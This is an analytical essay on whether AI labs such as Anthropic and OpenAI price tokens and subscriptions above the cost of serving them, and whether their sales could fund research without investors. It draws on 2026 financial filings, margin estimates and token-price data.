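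The models differ in size, which makes their prices hard to compare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only about 50 billion are active, a twentieth of the guess for the largest models. If hosts only just break even at $3.48 per million output tokens, a model that costs 20 times as much to run would cost about $70, and a lab charging $25 would lose about $45 per million. The largest models may cost more than 20 times as much per output token, because they are harder to run in large batches.

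So the comparison is reassuring only if hosts make large profits themselves, which they may well do. The same arithmetic as above, for 50 billion active parameters on older Nvidia chips that rent for $2.50 an hour, gives a cost of about $0.06 per million input tokens. Hosts were charging almost 30 times that. Some of the difference must cover idle chips and small batches, since a host with few users can't share the work among many requests, but that still leaves plenty of room for profit.

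Advertised prices can also be temporary, so a low price doesn't always mean low costs. DeepSeek's own price of $0.87 for output was a 75% discount due to end in May 2026. Some independent hosts are investor-backed start-ups that, like the labs, might accept losses to win customers. Their prices are better evidence of costs when many hosts charge about the same for a long time, because they probably can't all afford to lose money on every sale.

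### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before a planned stock-market listing. The accounts are mostly a test of whether token prices cover costs, because customers who paid by use provided 79% of its revenue from January to September and subscriptions provided 21%, according to Sacra.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It spent $8.9 billion on computing over the same period. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving therefore cost less than $3 billion, which leaves a margin of at least 82% after inference costs. That is consistent with the 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's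 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If the 85% covers the same six months, serving cost about $2.4 billion.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, and it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including research. Dividing that spending between research and customers takes some judgement, but even if all of it had gone to serving customers, it would have been 58% of revenue. Sacra rightly warns that this comparison doesn't give a gross margin, but it does show that inference cost much less than customers paid.

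Earlier estimates of gross margin were much lower. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used what was known about Anthropic's computing to estimate a margin of about 44% for the second quarter. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that would mean direct costs of about $6.5 billion. But Anthropic's entire computing bill turned out to be $5.6 billion, so the margin estimate was too low unless it counted large costs besides computing.

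The way Anthropic accounts for sales through cloud companies may make its gross margin look better. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the price. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full price as its own revenue. The effect on gross margin depends on how Anthropic records the cloud company's share.

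Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Anthropic's model, Amazon keeps $20, and inference costs Anthropic $15. If Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's $20 as a marketing cost, its gross margin is 85%. If it counts the $20 as a direct cost, the margin is 65%. If it counts only the $80 it receives as revenue, the margin is about 81%. Anthropic makes a gross profit in all three cases. But if any of the cloud companies' share pays for running the model, Anthropic's computing bill leaves out part of the cost of serving customers.

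### When a subscription loses money

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tested how much usage OpenAI and Anthropic allow their subscribers. It ran long coding and agent tasks on each plan until it hit the weekly limit, then worked out what the same tokens would have cost at API prices. According to TechSpot, the $200-a-month ChatGPT plan allowed up to about $14,000 of usage a month, and Anthropic's $200 plan about $8,000.

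*AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a blog post critical of the industry, concludes that OpenAI subsidises its customers by up to 70 times and Anthropic by up to 40 times, provided that API prices aren't themselves below cost. These multiples compare the subscription fee with the API price of the same usage, and that price includes the lab's profit. SemiAnalysis assumed that API prices are four times the cost. On that assumption, usage priced at $8,000 through the API costs Anthropic $2,000 to provide. Anthropic therefore loses $1,800 on a subscriber who pays $200 and uses the full allowance, and its cost is ten times the fee rather than 40 times.

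Hardly anyone uses everything. What matters is how much of the limit a subscriber can use before the fee stops covering the cost:

**break-even utilisation = monthly price ÷ (API value at full use × ratio of cost to API price)**

With a ratio of one quarter, the ChatGPT plan breaks even when a subscriber uses $200 ÷ ($14,000 × 0.25), or 5.7%, of the limit. The Claude plan breaks even at $200 ÷ ($8,000 × 0.25), or 10%. Someone who used up the ChatGPT plan's weekly limit in three weeks of the year, and didn't use the plan in the other 49, would be at about break-even.

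The labs are less likely to lose money on their cheaper plans because each dollar buys half as much usage as on the more expensive ones. SemiAnalysis estimated that the cheaper plans break even at 11.4% utilisation for OpenAI and about 20% for Anthropic. Losses grow quickly above those levels. At 25% utilisation, inference costs 1.25 times the fee for one of Anthropic's cheaper plans and more than four times the fee for the $200 ChatGPT plan.

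All these figures depend on the assumed ratio of cost to API price:

| Cost as a share of API price | Break-even, $200 ChatGPT plan | Break-even, $200 Claude plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 25% |
| 15% | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| 25% (SemiAnalysis) | 5.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 100% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

*AI's Affordability Crisis* calls the 25% assumption implausible. Anthropic's accounts, which came out four months later, suggest it was about right for Anthropic or even too high. If pay-by-use customers provided 79% of revenue in the first half of 2026, as they did over the first nine months, they paid about $12.9 billion. Serving all customers cost less than $3 billion. So even if subscribers had cost nothing to serve, inference for pay-by-use customers would have cost at most 23% of what they paid. The true figure could be higher if cloud companies bear some of the serving cost.

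On a rough calculation from the same numbers, Anthropic's subscriptions as a whole don't seem to have been sold below cost in the first half of the year. They brought in about $3.4 billion, or 21% of revenue, while serving customers cost an estimated total of less than $3 billion. If that estimate includes subscribers, their fees covered the cost of inference even on the unrealistic assumption that they accounted for all of it.

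A plan can make money overall and still lose a lot on some subscribers. If 90 of 100 subscribers to the $200 Claude plan used 4% of their limit and the other ten used 60%, average utilisation would be 9.6%, just under break-even at SemiAnalysis's ratio. Each heavy user would cost Anthropic $1,200 a month and each light user $80, though both pay $200. A few more heavy users would push the plan into loss.

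*AI's Affordability Crisis* quotes the head of a small company whose spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved it to token pricing in May 2026. If API prices are four times Anthropic's costs, usage at that level had been costing Anthropic 1.75 times what the company paid. One day isn't much evidence, and the company may have been unusual, but the increase suggests why Anthropic would want businesses to pay by use. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan now starts at $20 per person per month, with usage charged at API rates on top, so a heavy user on that plan no longer costs Anthropic more than they bring in.

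OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Its limits were far more generous in the SemiAnalysis test, so its plans break even only if subscribers use a smaller share of them. SemiAnalysis measured the most that subscribers could use, but not how much they actually use. Coding agents have probably increased usage, since they can work for hours without anyone typing. TechSpot reports that agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt.

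When computing is scarce, there is a case for valuing a subscriber's tokens at the API price. If developers are waiting to buy every token Anthropic can produce, $8,000 of usage on a $200 plan means up to $8,000 in lost sales. This holds only if the developers would pay full price and want the tokens when subscribers are using the chips. Even then, the loss is of possible profit, so investors don't have to put in $8,000 to cover it.

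### Who paid for ChatGPT's free users

OpenAI has far more free users than Anthropic, and serving them adds substantially to its costs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion was for paying users. The study concludes that 40–50% of the total, or around $4 billion, went to free users.

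ChatGPT had close to 900 million weekly users by the end of that year, so this comes to only about $5 per person. Free products that produce something other than text can cost much more. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's video app Sora 2 cost about $250 million to run in 2025 and produced perhaps 330 million videos.

OpenAI's reported gross margin depends heavily on how it classifies the roughly $4 billion it spent on inference for free users. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion. If it counts only the $4.5 billion it spent on paying users as a cost of serving, its gross margin is 66%. If it counts inference for all users, which Sevilla and colleagues put at $8.8 billion, the margin is 33%. Classifying the spending on free users as marketing is defensible, because free accounts are the main way OpenAI finds new subscribers.

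OpenAI seems to have counted the cost of serving free users as marketing. The Information first reported that OpenAI spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024. It later reported spending of $2 billion in the first half of 2025, which it described as nearly double the total for 2024. That would make the 2024 figure more than $1 billion. Sevilla and colleagues think the later figures include inference for free users and the earlier one doesn't. Inference for free users may also account for most of the $5.73 billion that OpenAI's accounts show for sales and marketing in all of 2025, which *AI's Affordability Crisis* treats as the price of keeping up hype.

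On these numbers, OpenAI's paying customers covered the cost of its free users. Paying customers paid $13.1 billion and cost $4.5 billion to serve, which left $8.6 billion, about twice what free accounts cost. Investors still funded OpenAI's research and much else, and without free users it would have needed about $4 billion less from them. But it could have kept answering free users' questions without investors if it had been willing to cut other spending.

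#### The margin during GPT-5's reign

Sevilla and colleagues also looked more closely at the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. They couldn't separate GPT-5 from OpenAI's other products, so they counted all of the company's revenue from those months, which was about $6 billion.

They assumed that inference costs rose and fell with revenue over the year. The four months brought in a little under half of the year's revenue, so they assigned the same share of the $8.8 billion to that period and added $200 million for networking and other equipment. That gave a little over $4 billion, including the cost of serving free users, and a gross margin of about 30%. Varying the assumptions gave margins of 25–45%.

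These figures were revised in March 2026, about five weeks after publication, because new information pointed to higher inference costs. The revision also removed inference for free users from the sales and marketing estimate, lowering it to $500 million. Together with about $1 billion for staff and $200 million for offices and administration, this uses up nearly all the remaining revenue. OpenAI roughly broke even on running its products before paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an old agreement, and it did not earn back what it had spent on developing GPT-5.

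OpenAI's 30% margin in 2025 was low for a software company and down from 40% in 2024, when it spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting against $4 billion of revenue. It was also far below Anthropic's margin of at least 82% in the first half of 2026. Free users and the difference in dates probably each explain a good part of that gap.

OpenAI's costs also depend heavily on one supplier. Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI recorded as its cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Microsoft charges less than the market rate, as Axios reported, its shareholders are subsidizing part of OpenAI's margin. If the discount saved OpenAI a fifth on all its inference, the $8.8 billion would have been $11 billion at full price, and the margin for the year would have been 16%.

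## Whether sales can pay for research and new models

Without investors, a lab would have to cover its research with the profit it makes on serving customers. The heads of the two largest labs blame their losses on the cost of the next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the company was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that the company loses money because it is already paying for a much larger one.

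### Each model as its own company

In a 2025 interview quoted in Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Amodei described a hypothetical lab that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and brings in $200 million from it in 2024. Each new model costs ten times as much as the one before and brings in twice its cost the following year.

| Year | Sales of the current model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
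|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

Each model brings in twice what it cost, yet the company's losses keep growing. If the company trained no models in 2026, it would collect $20 billion from its third model, more than twice its total losses up to then.

The example leaves out the cost of inference, which can turn the profit into a loss. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was about 40%. At that margin, $200 million of sales leaves $80 million after the cost of serving customers, which is $20 million less than the $100 million spent on training. A model whose sales are twice its training cost recovers that cost only if the gross margin is at least 50%. Amodei included inference in a later version of the example, which he gave in a February 2026 interview with the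 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In that version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion, so it makes $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on the next model.

Dubach points out that the example works only if customers pay ten times as much in total for each new model as for the last one, and do so before a cheap open-weight model catches up.

### What GPT-5 earned and what it cost

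OpenAI made a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of about 30%, during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. The gross profit therefore covered less than half of that spending, even before subtracting the cost of salaries, marketing and offices on the product side.

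The $5 billion figure depends largely on which research spending one attributes to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues counted everything OpenAI spent on research from April 2025, when it released its previous reasoning model, o3, until GPT-5 came out. But work on o3 and the earlier o1 probably taught OpenAI how to make GPT-5 reason, so one could count some of their cost too. Some of the spending from those months also went to failed experiments or to ideas that OpenAI will use in later models. Nobody has a principled way to divide these costs between models.

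The true figure may well be higher. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and assigned 35% of it to those four months. OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show $19.2 billion for the year, and 35% of that would be $6.7 billion.

GPT-5 might have paid for itself if it had lasted longer. At $500 million of gross profit a month, it needed ten months to earn back $5 billion, but it had only four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in what it reportedly called a "code red" effort to respond to competitors. Sevilla and colleagues also counted GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 together. By early 2026 the two models had made about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in research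 spending, and they might have broken even with another three months.

A lab's ordinary accounts can show whether its models as a group repay their development, without dividing costs between them. If every dollar of research belongs to some model, and every dollar of gross profit comes from one, then the models repay their development when gross profit exceeds what the lab spent on research one model lifetime earlier.

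Anthropic's accounts answer it in Amodei's favour. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which left a gross profit of $13.9 billion. That is more than the $9.7 billion it is thought to have spent on everything in 2025. It is also more than Anthropic spent on research in the same six months, which happens to be $9.7 billion as well. (Kahn describes this as computing, but Anthropic's whole computing bill for the period was $8.9 billion, so the figure probably includes researchers' pay.)

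Amodei's claim was false for GPT-5 but looks true for Anthropic's models in 2026. The main difference is that Anthropic's sales grew faster than its research spending. Its sales in the first half of 2026 were about three and a half times its sales in all of 2025.

### How much research a lab can fund from sales

Suppose computing is a lab's only cost and nobody outside gives it money. Its computing bill can then be no larger than its revenue. A gross margin of 50% leaves half of the computing for research, and a margin of 33% leaves a third. In general:

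**largest share of computing for research = gross margin**

Amodei used this rule in an example in the Patel interview. A lab pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half for research. Its gross margin of 67% is higher than the 50% of computing it devotes to research, so it makes a profit of $50 billion.

Real labs also pay staff, rent offices and advertise. If these other costs take a share of revenue, computing has to fit into what is left:

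**largest share for research = (gross margin – other costs) ÷ (1 – other costs)**

A lab with a 50% margin that spends 20% of its revenue on other things can spend the remaining 30% on computing for research and break even. Computing to serve customers takes the other 50% of revenue, so research can make up 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, of the lab's computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a margin of about 85% and spent about 49% of its revenue on everything except computing, so it could have used 71% of its computing for research and broken even. It used about 73% and had an operating loss of $693 million.

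#### Why growth needs outside money

The rule describes a lab that stays the same size. A lab with $10 billion of revenue and a 50% margin spends $5 billion on serving customers, and it breaks even if it spends the other $5 billion on research. Suppose it expects sales to triple next year and wants three times as much computing to match. It will then spend $15 billion on serving customers and, if it keeps the even split, $15 billion on research.

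But the lab has to develop next year's model this year. If a model costs as much to develop as it will later cost to serve, the lab has to spend $15 billion on research now, plus $5 billion to serve this year's customers. Sales cover half of that $20 billion, and investors have to supply the other $10 billion.

A higher margin makes it easier for a lab to fund research from sales. If sales multiply by *g* each year, and this year's research spending must equal next year's serving costs, the lab can pay for both research and serving from sales when its margin is at least *g* ÷ (1 + *g*).

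| Growth in a year | Margin needed, if computing is the only cost |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 60% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 5 times | 83% |

If computing were its only cost, Anthropic's 85% margin would pay for more than fivefold growth a year. After its other costs, it could pay for growth of about 2.4 times a year, not far below the threefold annual growth in computing that Amodei described for the industry. With OpenAI's 33% margin from 2025, which includes the cost of serving free users, a lab couldn't stay the same size. These estimates match this year's research to next year's serving, which is only a rule of thumb. A lab that found cheaper ways to improve its models could grow faster on the same sales.

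### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It spent about $20.9 billion, so it would have had to cut spending by 52% to cover its costs from sales alone.

Research would probably have had to shrink by much more than half. OpenAI can't easily stop paying for inference, since that is what it sells. If inference still took two-thirds of revenue, as it did in 2025, it cost about $6.7 billion and everything else cost $14.2 billion. Sales would have left only $3.3 billion for everything else, so that spending would have had to fall by 77%. OpenAI could make the cut smaller by limiting free accounts, and its margin may have improved since 2025.

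Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so it would have broken even if it had spent 3% less. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which cites two unusual costs: $5 billion for computing on expensive short-term deals, and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic would also have broken even if the short-term computing had been 11% cheaper.

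Anthropic's $567 million includes costs that OpenAI's adjusted figure probably leaves out. The table uses adjusted figures for both companies, and Anthropic's exclude pay in shares and the donation charges.

| | OpenAI, April–June | OpenAI, July–September | Anthropic, April–June | Anthropic, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
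| Adjusted spending | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $9.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Adjusted result | –$10.1 billion | –$10.9 billion | +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Spent per $1 of revenue | $2.50 | $2.09 | $0.81 | $0.85 |

The difference in revenue is somewhat exaggerated because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, counts the full price of all its sales through cloud companies, but that can't explain the $13 billion gap in results. OpenAI still depended on investors for about half of its spending, while Anthropic could have paid for almost all of its current level of research from sales.

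### What an operating loss leaves out

Labs pay much of their staff's income in shares, which uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. OpenAI awarded employees $6 billion of stock in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. If investors lost interest in AI, those shares would be worth less and employees might ask for cash instead, so a lab's cash costs could rise just as its funding fell.

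Anthropic's and OpenAI's net losses are misleading because they include large accounting charges. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss. According to Sacra, $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that lenders can swap for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so does the right to swap, and accountants record the increase as a loss. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, but its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Most of the difference came from a charge related to its conversion into a for-profit company.

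Customers rather than investors supplied the cash for Anthropic's day-to-day costs, including research, in the first nine months of 2026. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in that period, although it recorded an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Cash flow can exceed profit when a company pays staff in shares, collects from customers in advance or pays suppliers later. OpenAI, for example, owed Microsoft $3.6 billion at the end of 2025. The $6.6 billion doesn't subtract what Anthropic spent on lasting assets such as servers.

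**Promises to buy computing.** On November 2, Anthropic disclosed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A week later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic records the cost only when it receives the computing. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and most of the rest by 2045.

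Anthropic could avoid some of these payments, since about $213.8 billion of the earlier total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Other contracts are much stricter. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less than it promised at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver.

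Anthropic has more than enough money to meet the early payments, even if new funding stopped now. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in a stock-market offering, raising about $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these come to about $225 billion, roughly three times the first year's payments.

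### Whether growth closes the gap

Anthropic's computing contracts get harder to pay for after the first year. The company expects them to cost about $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic came close to breaking even, it spent 58% of its revenue on computing. At that ratio, it would need about $200 billion in annual sales to support $117 billion of computing. Sacra estimates that Anthropic was selling at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October.

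To average $200 billion over that period, Anthropic's sales would have to grow by very roughly 40–45% a year. They have been growing far faster than that, so the commitments look less reckless than the total suggests. But quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Anthropic says it expects growth to slow further. If sales levelled off at $80 billion a year, the promised computing alone would cost $37 billion a year more than Anthropic's revenue. Its cash could cover that gap for a few years.

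At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than one quarter's revenue and about 1.5% of what the company has promised its suppliers. Many of the contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years. So far, existing customers have mostly stayed and increased their spending, to about nine times what it was a year earlier. But the five largest accounted for around a quarter of revenue, so losing one or two would reduce it noticeably.

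Amodei thinks whether a lab makes a profit depends more on forecasting errors than on its age or size. A lab has to order computing before it knows how much it will sell. In the earlier example, it bought $100 billion of computing and expected to use half of it to bring in $150 billion. If customers want only half as much as expected, the lab takes in $75 billion and loses $25 billion, but it has $75 billion of computing free for research. If they want more than expected, it makes a large profit but has less computing left for research. At the 2025 DealBook Summit, before most of the 2026 contracts were signed, Amodei said that Anthropic plans for a scenario pessimistic enough that it expects to do better about nine times in ten.

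A fall in sales wouldn't immediately reduce research. Anthropic would still have to pay for computing that customers no longer wanted, and could use it for experiments until its money ran out.

OpenAI is further from covering its spending with sales, and whether it gets there depends on which recent quarter's revenue growth is more typical. From the second quarter to the third, its revenue rose by almost 50% and its spending by 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, sales would catch up with spending in about a year. But in the second quarter, revenue grew by only 18%. If it grew at that rate while spending rose by 24%, the loss would keep growing.

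#### If rivals spend whatever they earn

Faster sales growth won't make a lab profitable if research spending rises with sales. Patel raised this objection with Amodei, saying that a lab that stopped training new models would stay profitable for perhaps two months. He also argued that if more computing produces better models, a lab that earns more should spend more on research and never take a profit.

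Amodei answered that extra research spending brings diminishing returns. If a lab raises the share of its computing that goes to research from 50% to 70%, it can make its next training run only 1.4 times as large. If models improve by a similar amount each time computing grows by the same factor, a run 1.4 times as large brings a small improvement, and the lab might do better to spend the money on customers or engineers. Amodei also doesn't think computing can keep growing threefold every year, because the whole economy can't grow nearly that fast. Once training budgets level off, the next model will cost about as much as the current one, so a company whose models each make a profit will be profitable overall.

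Competition could still push margins towards zero. Amodei expects three or four companies to survive, as in cloud computing, because entry costs so much and because models differ in what they do well. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and prices stay above cost because no firm gains by producing more. Patel replied that there were already three leading labs and none was making money. He also doubted that models would stay different for long, since research ideas spread between AI labs unusually fast.

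OpenAI's accounts partly support Amodei's view. The company spent $2.11 on research and development for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.47 in 2025. Research spending grew about two and a half times between those years, while revenue grew three and a half times. If rivals were forcing OpenAI to raise research spending in step with sales, the ratio would have stayed the same. Altman expects the trend to continue, with a larger share of computing going to serving customers as revenue grows, according to Search Engine Journal.

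Anthropic's latest quarter is less encouraging. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because of the short-term deals, which it hopes to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. Competition may also have contributed. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while OpenAI was winning business partly through aggressive price cuts. That reduction is slightly larger than Anthropic's operating loss.

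## What prices and demand would do without the subsidy

Anthropic would hardly need to raise its prices to cover its current spending. OpenAI would have to more than double its prices, even if no customer used less as a result. Whether a lab could charge that much depends on how easily its customers can switch to a rival or to an open-weight model. In 2026 the average price US businesses paid per token instead fell by roughly half between late winter and October, while investors were still funding the labs.

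### Three prices that move differently

"The price of AI" can mean the price of a token, of a completed task, or of a fixed level of capability. Suppose last year's model takes 10,000 tokens to answer a hard question, at $10 per million. The answer costs 10 cents. This year's model costs half as much per token but reasons for longer and uses 60,000 tokens, so the answer costs 30 cents, three times as much. If a small new model can match last year's answer for 2 cents, the price of last year's capability has fallen by 80%.

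*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures what it costs to get a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. It calculates the cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on the test by the lowest prices on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting only models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score, it estimates that the cost of the same score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The uncertainty is wide (2.4 to 11.5 for science), and software engineering had only 13 data points, too few to rule out a price rise.

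Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models got bigger and reasoned for longer.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a similar split on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. After adjusting for capability, speed and other features, they estimate that token prices fell 71% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models. Companies rarely changed the price of a model already on sale, and when they changed the price of a popular one, they raised it as often as they cut it.

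| What the customer buys | How the price changes |
|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Rarely changes (Zhang and colleagues) |
| An average token on OpenRouter | Falls 17% a year (Zhang and colleagues) |
| A fixed benchmark score | Falls 80–90% a year (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| The top score available at the time | Rises 3 to 18 times a year (Gundlach and colleagues) |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates from 62 list prices between 2020 and 2026 that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for the most expensive. This evidence is weaker because the trend lines explain at most 31% of the variation in prices. Du also sorts models into tiers by price, so a model that gets cheap enough moves to a lower tier, which hides part of the decline.

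Some of the long-run fall in prices would probably have happened without subsidies. Any host can sell an open-weight model, so hosts have little margin to give up, and price falls for these models should mostly reflect lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that, for open-weight models alone, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a little over 3 for better methods. If funding stopped, labs would keep the efficiency they have already gained, but someone would have to pay for the research needed for further gains.

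### Why token prices fell in 2026

Ramp calculates an effective price by dividing what US businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic by the number of tokens they use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. By late October it was 48% below its February peak, which Ramp by then put at $1.22. A separate index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54% since May (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). Ramp's price then fell another 21% in a month, according to its lead economist (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

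An average like this can fall without anyone cutting prices. When an agent works on a long task, it rereads the whole conversation at every step. Labs store that text in a cache and charge much less for rereading it than for new input. Suppose an agent uses a million tokens on Anthropic's Fable 5, of which 970,000 come from the cache at $1 per million, 25,000 are new input at $10 per million and 5,000 are output at $50 per million. The million tokens cost $1.47 in total, far below the list price of either new input or output. As businesses use agents for more long tasks, their average price per token falls even as their bills rise.

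Customers can also move to cheaper models. On the cloud platform Vercel, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15% (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). OpenAI's big price cut came only on July 30, so most of that gap probably reflects a shift to cheaper models and more cached text.

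The labs did cut prices too. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change (prices per million tokens) |
|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output |
| August 10 | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's temporary launch price of $2 and $10 permanent |
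| August 21 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 for three months |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with cached text at $0.25, down from $1 for Fable 5 |
| September 22 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. On the same day, Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5 |

In the Fable example, the cheaper cache alone cuts the bill by about half, from $1.47 to $0.74. Woolf puts the saving at 70–75%, which would be right if cached text made up nearly the whole bill.

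Greater efficiency explains some of the price cuts. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. But efficiency can't explain much of the cut to Luna's price, because OpenAI had announced the model only five weeks earlier and the cost of serving it is very unlikely to have fallen fivefold in that time. Either the old price included a very large margin or the new one leaves little or none.

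Competition is a better explanation for Luna. OpenAI's chart, which Woolf reproduces, shows that without the cut Luna would have been worse value per task than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that firms were turning to Chinese and open-weight models to stretch their budgets, but few American companies had switched. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used open models. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) compares these models to low-cost airlines, which carry a small share of passengers but limit what the big airlines can charge. OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other. Between August 1 and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar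 AI boom*).

It is less clear how much businesses saved by choosing weaker models. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% during August, and some companies had made a cheaper model the default for their staff. By December, Kharazian thought that price cuts at every level of capability explained the slowdown in spending better than the switch to weaker models did. Companies tend to move to better models as they gain experience, and these models' share of a firm's AI spending rises from 25% after its first month to 64% by month 21.

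Lower costs and thinner profit margins probably covered most of the summer's price cuts. If investors had paid for them, losses should have grown faster than sales, which didn't happen in the third quarter. OpenAI's adjusted loss grew by 8% while its revenue grew by almost 50%. Anthropic's spending per dollar of revenue rose slightly, but mainly because of expensive short-term computing. The late-September cuts came too late to affect the third-quarter accounts much.

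#### Token prices and chip rents

Chip rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) concludes that providing AI costs more than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing. The two price trends don't show that, because the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces. If chip rent rose by half but a new model needed half as much computing, the earlier estimate of about $0.40 to read a million tokens would fall to about $0.30.

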